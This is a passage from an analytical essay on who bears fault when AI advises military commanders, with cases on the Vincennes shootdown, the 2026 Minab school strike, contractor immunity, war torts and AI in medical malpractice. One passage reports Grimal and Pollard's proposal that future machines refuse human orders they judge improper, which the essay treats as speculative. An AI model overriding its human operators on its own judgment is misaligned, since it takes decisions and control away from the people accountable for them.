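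Fogarty concluded that nobody in the US Navy had been negligent and recommended no discipline. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used Aegis as his only source of tactical information. Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist for advice because the crew's memories differed so much from the ship's recordings. He drew on their work to suggest that the operator, under stress and convinced he was tracking an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The two advisers called this "scenario fulfillment".

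General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, accepted that explanation for the operator but criticised the air-defence adviser, because the operator had been yelling and a glance at the console would have exposed his mistake. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, and sent the adviser a non-punitive letter of censure. Crowe disagreed, arguing that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle and that Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. He added that such letters are meant to be private, which was impossible after so much publicity. The Defense Secretary had the letter withdrawn, so nobody was disciplined. The Navy later gave Rogers a medal for his period in command.

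Crowe's argument about the outcome concerns causation and does not show that the adviser took reasonable care. Stress can explain why an operator misread a screen during a gun battle, but it is a weaker excuse for the officer whose job was to assess such reports before they reached the captain. Crist's mild censure seems fairer than no finding of fault. The adviser has a partial defence, because the ship's arrangements also made him relay radio messages, which Fogarty thought had reduced his ability to assess the aircraft independently. Rogers has a better defence, because he held his fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, his original limit, and then acted on what a trusted officer told him.

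Rogers had still heard a warning that the aircraft might be an airliner. Crowe thought Rogers was entitled to suspect it "until proved otherwise", and said at a news conference reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* that Rogers never got the clear evidence he thought he needed. Crowe's view reverses the presumption of civilian status. Suspicion was also a poor starting point in the Gulf, where at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one control centre in a single week that July. Crowe can fairly claim only that the gunfight, the airfield and the unanswered radio warnings made this flight look more dangerous than most. The airliner's crew were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian distress frequency.

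The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, partly because of its course, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. His judgment shows that an officer could interpret the evidence differently at the time. It does not prove that Rogers was unreasonable, because the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading toward it.

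### Advice that a commander cannot assess

The Vincennes adviser could have checked the height in a second, but a commander may have no quick way to check a complicated plan. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators thought was a mistake, but it proved decisive. The Oxford philosopher Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military software to show it too. A system might recommend sending a tank into a town where officers would normally send infantry on foot. It may have calculated that there are few enemy infantry nearby and that speed will be decisive, but the commander may see only a plan that looks likely to get the crew killed.

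A commander can easily defend refusing an AI's plan when accepted military practice supports the refusal. If the plan was brilliant, she has given up an advantage, but that loss may never become visible. Simpson points out that nobody can know even afterwards how the rejected plan would have turned out, so an investigator would struggle to prove that the refusal caused a defeat.

Refusing such advice will therefore rarely be negligent, but it can be. Suppose the commander knows that the system outperformed experienced staff when the army tested it on this kind of decision. If she has an hour to have her staff test the plan's assumptions but dismisses the plan without asking them to, she is careless in the same way as an officer who approves a strike without opening the image. If she has them examine the plan and still rejects it, she has made a judgment that other reasonable commanders might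 share.

Simpson goes further and argues that if an army knows that a system's recommendations will achieve its objectives better and with less risk, commanders have a duty to comply. Responsibility would then move to the officials who authorised the system, and a commander who used it as instructed would deserve neither blame nor praise for the result. His argument fits a choice between tanks and infantry better than a decision about whether a building is a clinic, because Article 57 puts the duty to verify on the people who plan or decide on an attack. Simpson also notes that enemies adapt, so a system that performed well in training may do worse in combat. Armies may therefore not often have the knowledge his argument requires.

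Designers may even make a system somewhat unpredictable on purpose because, as Jenks notes for the Lieber Institute, an enemy finds it harder to counter a force that behaves unpredictably. But by the time the commander receives the system, the designers will already have set how much risk it allows. She may override it because she would never have accepted that level of risk herself, and this is a legitimate reason.

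A commander should treat an unexplained recommendation to strike differently from an unexplained warning. If the software identifies an ordinary-looking house as a command post and nobody can explain why, she has little evidence to overcome the presumption that the house is civilian. If it warns that a command post may contain patients, she can often wait and look again, even when nobody can explain the warning. In both cases, her inability to assess the advice is a reason to hold fire, unless waiting would endanger her own troops.

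There is little good evidence on how often officers refuse sound advice. The West Point cadets rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but this rate does not measure distrust. Only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so the figure probably includes many cadets whose first answer already agreed with the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* also notes that some cadets may have been confident in their own answer.

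### How one-sided blame changes decisions

Commanders notice which decisions get people punished. Suppose, as a simplification, that a commander cares only about her own career. She believes the software's advice is right with probability p. The army imposes a penalty F if she follows wrong advice and a penalty O if she overrides right advice. Her expected penalty is (1 − p) × F if she follows the advice and p × O if she overrides it, so she will follow it when p is greater than F / (F + O).

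| Penalty for following wrong advice | Penalty for overriding right advice | She follows the advice if its chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Anything above zero |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | Above 50% |
| 9 | 1 | Above 90% |

If she is punished only for overriding, she will approve a strike that she thinks is probably a mistake, and if she is punished only for following, she will reject good advice unless she is certain it is right. Equal penalties would lead her to attack a building that is only slightly more likely to be military than civilian. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the penalties in the last row give her the right incentive when the AI recommends a strike.

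The same weights set a low threshold for heeding a warning. Wrongly dismissing a warning kills civilians, while wrongly heeding one loses a target, so she should hold fire even if the warning has only slightly more than a 10% chance of being right. The ratio changes if waiting could kill her own crew, so the force-protection argument matters more on a ship under attack than in a targeting cell.

All these penalties depend on the outcome, which she cannot fully control. If investigators instead judge her on what she checked, she can protect herself by checking, whether or not she follows the advice.

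It is difficult to predict whether officers will be blamed more for following a recommendation to strike or for rejecting it. A strike on a clinic leaves bodies and usually starts an inquiry, while a rocket crew's escape may be recorded only in a log. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which would also favour refusing. But an officer who regularly rejects nominations will stand out in the software's records, especially if headquarters measures approvals per hour. Jurors may also judge an officer who overrides a recommendation differently from one who follows it.

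The Navy's treatment of the Stark and the Vincennes could have encouraged captains to fire. The Stark's captain, who did not fire, lost his command and received a reprimand, while Rogers, who did fire, was cleared. The facts were different, and two cases do not establish a policy, but Fogarty listed the attack on the Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision.

An army could also keep a person in the process mainly so that there is someone to blame. Simpson imagines a defence system that must hit 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to authorise it. She could release the button, but she has no time to judge any of the targets. Simpson thinks making her liable for mistakes would be exploitative. An investigator should not treat someone as negligent for failing to override a system if they had no realistic opportunity to do so.

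### Could a commander be obliged to use AI?

A commander who fears blame for overriding software could choose never to consult it. Whether the law allows this depends on her duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Software that checks a building against recent imagery could be one of the technical means the ICTY committee expected commanders to use.

Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, argue that the duty to take precautions will require future commanders to use AI systems. They would also have the machine refuse some human orders, for instance if it detected that revenge had motivated them. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system correcting a pilot's mistake, but acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019. Their proposal concerns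 future machines with far greater decision-making abilities than a program that ranks targets, so an investigator cannot use it to determine what today's commander had to do.

A more modest argument for a duty does apply to current software. Wolf treats a precaution as feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military cost, and sees no inherent reason why AI must make more false identifications than people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff review 100 proposed targets, ten of them civilian. They catch six and approve the other 94, including four civilian buildings. A software check taking half a minute per target would need 47 minutes for those 94. If it caught two of the four civilian buildings and wrongly sent five genuine targets back for review, most commanders planning strikes for the next day would have little excuse for skipping it. During an incoming attack, a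 47-minute delay could make the check impracticable. If the software used the same outdated records as the staff, it would catch none of the four and only add delay.

In the legal debate over precision-guided bombs, the common view is that an army need not buy them, but that a commander who has them may have to use them if they would spare civilians and the cost is reasonable. By analogy, a commander could be at fault for ignoring a useful program already running on her screen, but not for lacking one her army never bought.

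Human Rights Watch gives reasons to be cautious about such a duty. It argues that testers can assess AI systems only partially, that opacity makes the results less reliable, and that an army cannot comply with the law of war if it fields a system without understanding how it behaves. If so, a commander could hardly be negligent for refusing to use that system. The ICRC's *The Risks and Inefficacies of AI Systems in Military Targeting Support* (2024) also disputes that AI makes targeting more precise, citing poor training data and uncertainty about where information came from. These objections are strongest against untested software, and they do not explain why a commander should ignore a system with a good record on the same kind of building.

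Anyone who argues for a duty to use AI must therefore accept a duty to test it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that once an army uses a decision-support system in targeting, the duty to verify includes measures to make sure the system is accurate and reliable. That work falls mainly on the people who field and maintain the system.

The best-supported duty is to consult an available system before a planned strike if the system has proved good at spotting protected buildings, it uses different information from that used to nominate the target, and there is time. The commander does not have to obey a warning, but she should be able to explain why she dismissed it. The argument for a duty to use software that proposes new targets is much weaker, because the law of war does not require her to find more targets.

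## Dividing fault for the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during morning lessons. Senior US officers had reportedly dismissed warnings about many targets at once before the strike, and none of them has publicly explained why. Many people had handled the target by the time it was hit, so an investigator has to judge several possible lapses as well as the final approval.

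### How a school stayed on the target list

Reports agree that most of the dead were children, but their counts differ. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that at least 156 people died, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died, and Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had been killed. In September, Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* noted that there was still no final count.

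The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers were gone and the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. An image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the yard. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, still coded the building as military. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used that coding to create the strike coordinates.

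Part of the military apparently had better information. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), a source told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes to the site, but that its findings never reached the target database.

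The military kept its target intelligence in two databases, MIDB and its intended replacement, MARS. Both carried warnings that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it, according to a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026). Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated mobile ones that could threaten US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They left many lower-priority entries unchanged, some with ten-year-old information. CNN's three sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two gave "expediency" as the reason.

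Approval would normally have involved more checks. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual process for fixed sites that planners choose in advance. Central Command keeps a list of these targets, military lawyers scrutinise it, and reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new images. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab.

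Accounts of the impacts also differ. Just Security counted three strikes on the school compound, while the UN mission concluded that missiles hit the school twice, a short time apart. According to the mission, the second missile killed many children who had moved to the upper floor after the first. Just Security reports that the second missile hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils.

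The UN mission also concluded that the school building was the "intended point of impact". This does not show that anyone meant to attack a school, because a missile aimed with coordinates from an out-of-date database can hit its intended point when the people who aimed it are wrong about what stands there.

### The unpublished investigation

Central Command soon had good evidence that the United States was responsible for the strike. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the first two stages of the standard damage review pointed to the United States within a week. The Pentagon then assigned a separate investigation to an unnamed general from outside Central Command, who reportedly submitted the findings to Central Command in April.

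Lawmakers demanded the findings in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold them until after the midterm elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The Pentagon had still not published the report by early December, after the November elections. Almost everything the public knows about the decisions before the strike therefore comes from unnamed officials, who may be shielding their own part of the decision chain from blame.

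Central Command also decided against the third stage of the damage review, in which DIA analysts normally study all available imagery and intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation replaced this stage because the investigators had to be separate from any agency involved in the strike. That concern is reasonable, since DIA supplied the coding. But DIA could have assembled the images while someone else judged its conduct. The concern about independence also applies to Central Command, which received a report on its own targeting and kept it for months.

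Central Command has also let only a few officers see what witnesses told the investigators. If those interviews explained why staff bypassed the warnings, other officers needed to know while the United States was still striking Iran. A separate safety inquiry could have passed on the lesson without deciding who was at fault.

In September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission saw the strike as a reckless failure to verify the target, but could have said more to make its case convincing. The White House and State Department rejected the report. The mission relied on interviews, imagery, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. That evidence can show where the missiles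 were aimed, but the finding of recklessness depends on what American officers knew, and the evidence of that is mainly in records the Pentagon has withheld.

### Whether AI contributed

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people rather than AI. They said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, but analysts had put this compound on a list long before the war. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the error, because even an internet search could have revealed the school.

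A preliminary inquiry did not settle whether AI models or other data programs were to blame for the strike, and The New York Times reported in March that investigators were examining the question. According to Futurism, officials told the newspaper that the strike was ultimately "human error", whatever the investigators found.

In September, Bloomberg reported that over-reliance on AI was one of several causes of the strike, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists the others as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts. Its headline puts more blame on AI than this list does. The list does not suggest that AI alone caused the strike or that a program mistook a school for a base.

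These accounts may be compatible, since a person could have mislabelled the building and software could still have contributed by speeding up later work. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets the military generate and select targets faster than people can validate them. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in DIA's old codes without a verification step, it would have made someone else's mistake look like the result of careful analysis.

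There is still little evidence that speed was a cause of the strike. The Belgrade embassy bombing shows that faulty databases can put the wrong building on a target list without any AI, and pressure from Pentagon leaders could have rushed the staff at Minab whatever tools they used. An investigator could settle much of this from the system logs, which should show whether Maven nominated or ranked the building, which data it used, and whether the user could see how old the data were. Software could also have helped prevent the strike. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person.

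### What each group knew and could have checked

One person's fault does not reduce another's. In many American civil cases, a jury divides fault into percentages that add up to 100, because the percentages decide who pays. A military investigator has a different task and should ask what each person knew, what they could have checked, and whether checking would probably have prevented the deaths.

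Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list contains 1,000 outdated entries and three people compare each entry with a recent image, each independently catching 80% of the errors. Eight errors get through. If one person stops checking, 40 get through, an increase of 32. If only one person is checking and that person stops, the number rises from 200 to 1,000, an increase of 800. Someone who skips a check because colleagues are also checking has a partial excuse, but only if there was good reason to believe the colleagues were checking.

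DIA's staff kept the target database and had the wrong code for the site, which they could have corrected using commercial satellite images. Updating the code would almost certainly have prevented the strike. Their defence is that the databases carried warnings telling users to update the entries, and that nobody can keep thousands of records current. If an analyst recorded that the site was a school and no procedure carried the note into the target database, the analyst did the job properly. The investigator should then concentrate on whoever kept the tools separate or knew that such notes never reached the database.

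US doctrine, as Just Security describes it, requires current data and a review of all sources, so targeting officers may not simply accept an inherited code. The warnings appeared in the platform where staff developed targets, so these officers had reason to doubt the entry even if nothing on the screen mentioned a school. This weakens Albergotti's suggestion that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target.

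Their best defence is that they had been told to work on launchers and aircraft first. Those priorities were sensible, but they did not require anyone to attack entries that had not yet been checked. A naval base stays in place, so planners could have left an unchecked building off the first day's list. If comparing an entry with a recent image takes 20 minutes, 1,000 entries would occupy about 42 analysts for one eight-hour day. The checks could take longer, but a force that had months to prepare for a war would need a good explanation for not finding the time. An officer who reported the problem and was overruled has a much better defence than one who dismissed the warning.

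Under US doctrine, a military lawyer reviews targets at each level of command. Just Security argues that a review based on DIA's code would not have exposed the error, which makes this a failure of the system rather than of one lawyer. That is right if the file only listed the building as part of a base. But the age of the information bears directly on whether an attacker has done everything feasible to verify a target, and a lawyer can ask about it without knowing how to read a satellite image. If the lawyers knew about the warnings, they should have advised their commander to have the site checked or remove it as a target. If nobody told them, the investigator should ask why the warnings did not accompany the file.

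If CNN's sources are right, the senior commanders who approved the targets are most at fault, because they knew that the normal check had not been done. Just Security wrote in March that command responsibility for a war crime was unlikely without evidence that commanders had been specifically warned about the misclassification. CNN's later reporting does not supply that evidence, because the warnings it describes were that information was old, not that a particular building was a school.

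A general warning can still matter a great deal. Suppose a commander approves strikes on 200 fixed sites using ten-year-old data, and one in 50 of these sites has become civilian. Each strike has only a 2% chance of hitting a civilian building by mistake, but across the list the commander should expect about four such mistakes, and there is a 98% chance of at least one. A commander who waives the check for the whole list has accepted this combined risk, and an investigator should judge that decision as well as the single strike.

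This arithmetic alone does not prove recklessness, because the risk must also be unjustified. Here the warnings included a specific remedy, and commanders could probably have postponed strikes on the fixed sites with little military disadvantage. If they knew that the entries were years old and that some might be wrong, and had no military reason to hurry with this compound, their conduct looks reckless. If staff had told them that someone had already checked the important sites, it looks closer to negligence or an honest mistake.

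Some of the fault may lie with the leaders who set the pace and staffing. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, reports that the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and later eliminated their positions, and she connects those cuts directly to the deaths at Minab. The link is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody has shown that one of those people would have reviewed the Minab entry. Pressure for targets is easier to connect to the strike, since CNN's sources said it led analysts to leave lower-priority entries unchecked. The investigator needs to know whether anyone told the leaders about this. A senior leader who demands targets without asking what staff will skip is also careless. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the fleet commander admitted a similar failure, saying he had not added up the risks beforehand.

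Palantir supplied the Maven software, and no public evidence shows that a defect in it put the school on the target list. If the display showed the warnings clearly, the software worked properly in that respect. Palantir could bear some fault if the design let an officer dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click, although the military might have asked for that feature.

The table lists the evidence that could change the judgment of each group.

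| Group | Would make the fault more serious | Would make it less serious |
|---|---|---|
| Database keepers | They read the note about the school and left the code alone | They had no access to the tool that held the note |
| Targeting officers | A recent image was in the file and nobody opened it | They asked for more time and a superior refused |
| Lawyers | They knew that the data was ten years old | The file gave no date and they had reason to think that staff had checked it |
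| Approving commanders | They waived the warnings for the whole list to save time | Staff wrongly told them that the updates were complete |
| Leaders who set pace and staffing | Subordinates told them which checks they would have to skip | Subordinates said that they could meet the schedule safely |
| Supplier | It knew that users were missing the warnings and told nobody | It reported the problem and the military kept the design |

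Just Security leaves open whether firing the last missile or missiles was a separate decision. It was if someone saw the result of the first impact and then launched another missile. It probably was not if the crew launched them all before the first one landed, although newer Tomahawks can receive a new target in flight. To settle this, an investigator needs the launch times, the missile type and a record of who was watching the site. Just Security also leaves open whether AI played a part and which individual, if any, had the duty to update the code. Unless that individual is identified, no one can be charged with dereliction under Article 92 for failing to update it.

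### Blaming the last person, or blaming the software

People who look for one culprit often choose whoever touched the decision last. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its owners, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed that a valve had been signaled to close, but not that it had stuck open. Many accounts still blamed the operators for failing to understand what was happening.

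At Minab, the people most exposed to this error are the sailors who launched the missiles and the officers who entered the coordinates. The sailors almost certainly had no way to check a building hundreds of kilometres away. The officers had more opportunity to check, but others had designed the process they followed and set its pace. Punishing only these sailors and officers would also teach the wrong lesson, because their replacements would have the same databases and deadlines.

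Elish's idea can be overused. The last person is sometimes seriously at fault, and a commander with authority to wait is not a crumple zone just because other people were careless too. Fault depends on how much real control the person had. A good test is whether a careful officer in the same post would probably have stopped the strike. A careful senior commander who saw the warnings probably would have, but a careful member of the launch crew probably would not.

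Blaming the software creates the opposite problem, because no person has to answer for the strike. Nobody can court-martial a program or ask it to explain itself, and a finding that "the AI did it" would not show victims who chose the data, ignored the warning or accepted the error rate. For this reason, Crootof argues that even a confirmed role for AI should not distract from the process in which the military used it. Blaming the process can also leave nobody accountable. A US official told Cohen that the failures behind the Minab strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That may be true, but someone still had a duty at each layer.

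The CIA avoided both errors to some extent after the embassy bombing in Belgrade. In 2000 it dismissed one officer and disciplined six others, including managers, for their parts in choosing the wrong building. The dismissed officer may have taken too much of the blame, but the agency looked beyond the person who had marked the location on the map, and an investigator of the Minab strike could do the same.

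### Suppliers, officials and immunity from lawsuits

Relatives of the children could try to sue the company that supplied the software, the officials who bought it or the US government, but American law blocks nearly all of these claims, for different reasons.

A supplier's first protection is the rule the Supreme Court set out in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). In that case, a Marine pilot drowned in a helicopter crash, and his father blamed the design of the escape hatch. Under the rule, a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The rule protects suppliers of machine-learning systems less well than suppliers of ordinary parts, because the government may approve a system's purpose without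 specifying how much weight it should give to an aerial or a fence. The supplier may then struggle to show that the harmful behaviour followed a precise specification.

The second protection is broader. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had worked on the Aegis system aboard the USS Vincennes. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. The law that lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence excludes claims arising from combatant activities in time of war, and the judges held that the same policy barred the claims against the companies. They reasoned that a military force at war owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it attacks, even when it attacks them by mistake. This precedent would be an immediate obstacle to a claim against Palantir over Minab.

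In 2009 another appeals court extended a similar protection to contractors whose employees worked under military command at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The protection is weakest when a contractor departs from the military's instructions. That was the dispute in Hencely v. Fluor, a soldier's suit over a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan. A software company that hid test results from the military would have a weaker claim to protection than one that delivered what the military had ordered.

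Officials who buy or approve a system are also protected. A 1988 statute makes the government the defendant when its employees are negligent at work, and the government then relies on its own immunity. A separate exclusion bars claims arising in a foreign country, so the Minab families would probably lose even if the strike were not a combatant activity. Article 92 does not apply to civilian officials either. The remaining sanctions are dismissal, a poor evaluation or questions from Congress, which depend on the official's superiors or on politics.

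There are respectable reasons for these rules. If every battlefield mistake led to a lawsuit, companies might refuse to supply armies, or might charge the government enough to cover the risk. Courts are also badly placed to examine tactics and secret intelligence. Crootof emphasises that the rules leave taxpayers, troops and foreign civilians to bear the losses, while suppliers have a financial incentive to make strong claims about their products.

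Contracts could close part of the gap without reopening the courts to every claim. The Pentagon could require a supplier to disclose test results by type of building and region, report faults within days, and repay money if it conceals them. The government can already sue under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages against a contractor that knowingly misleads it to obtain payment. But the government would have to choose to sue, and an official who approved the system may not want to publicise its faults.

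### Paying without proof of fault

In a 2022 article, Crootof proposed a different remedy, a system of "war torts" under which a state would pay for the civilian harm it causes in war whether or not the attack was lawful. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. International law already requires a state to repair the harm from its unlawful acts, but it usually gives injured civilians no direct way to claim, and it requires no payment for harm from a lawful strike.

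War torts would help most when nobody could reasonably have prevented the error. Suppose a well-tested system and two careful officers all misidentify a clinic as a command post, and patients die in the attack. No one was negligent and the attack may have been lawful, but war torts would let the patients' families claim compensation without anyone being found at fault. Investigators might also feel less pressure to find someone to blame, and witnesses might speak more freely if compensation did not depend on their colleagues' guilt.

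The United States has sometimes paid without admitting fault. In 1996 it settled Iran's case over Flight 655, paying $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each other victim. At those rates, compensation for 156 deaths at Minab, 120 of them children, would come to about $29 million if all the adults earned a wage. After the embassy bombing, the United States paid $4.5 million to the Chinese victims and their families. Both payments followed demands from governments that had some power to press for them. A farmer injured near a raid in Syria has far less power, but a war torts system would give him a claim of his own.

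One objection is that the payments would be too small to change anything. Twenty-nine million dollars is trivial to a department that spends hundreds of billions a year, and a commander who needs targets by morning will not slow down because the treasury may pay later. Crootof argues that compensation would create incentives that careless leaders would find harder to undermine. That is more likely if the money comes from the responsible command's budget and every claim produces a public finding about what went wrong. Without these features, a war torts system would mainly help victims, which is still worth doing.

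Another objection is that paying for lawful harm would blur the line between lawful and unlawful attacks. A state could come to see civilian deaths as acceptable as long as it paid compensation, and then resist any further inquiry. Crootof's proposal addresses this by keeping criminal law in place alongside the payments, much as a driver may face both a civil claim and a prosecution after the same crash. The risk remains, because governments tend to want embarrassing inquiries to end, so the rules should state that a payment does not end an investigation.

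Some soldiers would also object that liability would burden the more careful side. An enemy that hides among civilians would increase the compensation its opponent owes, and an armed group with no money would pay nothing. A commander worried about cost might refuse a lawful attack that would have saved lives. Making a defender pay a share when it deliberately placed civilians near a target could reduce the problem, but that would require another difficult inquiry into fault.

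The greatest obstacle to a war torts regime is that states would have to agree to it. The US government rejected the UN mission's findings and has kept its own report unpublished, so it is unlikely to accept an international body that could order it to pay. A national compensation law would be easier to pass, though the state would then judge claims against itself. If the reported facts about Minab are right, the United States failed to take feasible precautions, and the existing law of state responsibility requires it to repair the harm even without a war torts regime.

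## Medical malpractice when software advised the clinician

American courts rarely hear lawsuits over mistaken strikes, but they regularly hear malpractice suits against doctors, and some of these involve software. A doctor who accepts a program's reading of a heart scan is in much the same position as the clinic commander, because in both cases a trained person made a decision with a machine's advice and someone else was harmed. Malpractice law therefore gives investigators a tested way to judge such decisions, although courts have applied it mostly to older software.

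### How malpractice law sets the standard of care

In an ordinary negligence case, jurors decide what a reasonable person would have done, and common practice is only one piece of evidence. Malpractice law has traditionally let the medical profession set the standard instead. *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025) explains that New Jersey judges tell jurors to measure a doctor against the "knowledge and skill normally possessed and used by the average physician". Because jurors do not know what average doctors do, each side calls doctors as expert witnesses. A patient usually needs an expert unless the mistake would be obvious to anyone, such as operating on the wrong leg.

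A standard based on custom protects a careless doctor if the rest of the profession is equally careless. In Helling v. Carey (1974), a 32-year-old woman lost most of her sight to glaucoma after her eye doctors failed to test her for it. They had followed the custom of their specialty, which was not to test patients under 40 because only one in 25,000 had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court found them negligent anyway. The decision attracted heavy criticism, and few courts have followed it.

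The Helling ruling placed a heavy burden on doctors. If the test takes two minutes, they would spend about 830 hours testing for every case they found. A custom of approving targets without opening the attached image would be much harder to defend. If one nomination in 50 is wrong and the image would expose half of those errors (both figures are invented), staff who spent 20 seconds on each image would prevent one wrong strike for every 33 minutes of work. An investigator could think the Helling ruling went too far and still not accept that custom as an excuse.

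The American Law Institute moved away from custom in May 2024, when its members approved a restatement of malpractice law, according to The ALI Adviser. Section 5 requires the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances, including the state of medical knowledge and the resources available. Custom informs this standard but does not determine it, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* notes that juries can sometimes override a customary practice that falls short. The restatement does not go as far as Helling, which its commentary calls anomalous. About 40% of states used the language of reasonable care before the restatement. As of March 2025, no reported opinion had examined the new text.

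Section 6 keeps expert witnesses. It also lets a doctor use compliance with an authoritative guideline as evidence of reasonable care, but does not let a patient use a breach of it to prove negligence. Military investigators generally take the opposite approach, since breaking a unit's rule on viewing imagery is often the clearest evidence against an officer.

English courts start from Bolam (1957), in which a patient broke bones during electric shock treatment given without muscle relaxants. Under the Bolam rule, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if other doctors disagree. In Bolitho (1997), the House of Lords added that judges may reject expert opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis. Together, the rules would suit a board of officers judging the clinic commander. If several experienced officers testified that they also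 approved strikes without opening images, the board could ask them why it made sense to skip a check that took seconds.

### Following or rejecting the software's advice

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) considers how these rules would apply to a doctor who consults AI. It sorts cases by whether the software recommends standard care, whether the advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. The table applies this scheme to a patient with migraines who could take either the drug doctors usually prescribe or a promising but riskier one.

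| Software recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual drug | Right | Follows it | Recovers | No |
| Usual drug | Right | Rejects it | Suffers harm | Yes |
| Usual drug | Wrong | Follows it | Suffers harm | No |
| Usual drug | Wrong | Rejects it | Recovers | No |
| Unusual drug | Right | Follows it | Recovers | No |
| Unusual drug | Right | Rejects it | Suffers harm | No |
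| Unusual drug | Wrong | Follows it | Suffers harm | Yes |
| Unusual drug | Wrong | Rejects it | Recovers | No |

The doctor is liable only when she prescribes the unusual drug and it harms the patient, whatever the software advised. She avoids liability if she does what she would have done without the software, so Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use AI is as a "confirmatory tool". AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports their worry that this incentive encourages doctors to ignore AI in the cases where it could improve on standard care.

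Legal scholars have since argued about how long standard care will remain legally safe. If doctors come to follow reliable software routinely, a doctor who rejects correct advice could become liable, and one who follows wrong advice could be protected. The protection is likely to come first, perhaps well before the liability, because many states excuse a doctor who uses a treatment that a respectable minority of the profession accepts. The same rule would protect doctors who keep to older methods. Mock trials in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) suggest that following AI advice already helps the doctor.

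The 2024 restatement could make standard care a weaker defence, because it allows jurors to decide that the usual treatment was not good enough. If large trials favoured the unusual drug for this kind of patient and the software cited them, a doctor who prescribed the usual drug without reading the advice could no longer rely entirely on custom. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau worry instead that if the law pushes doctors to defer to software, they may lose the skill to notice when the software gets worse. That danger seems remote while the respectable-minority rule lets doctors keep practising the old way.

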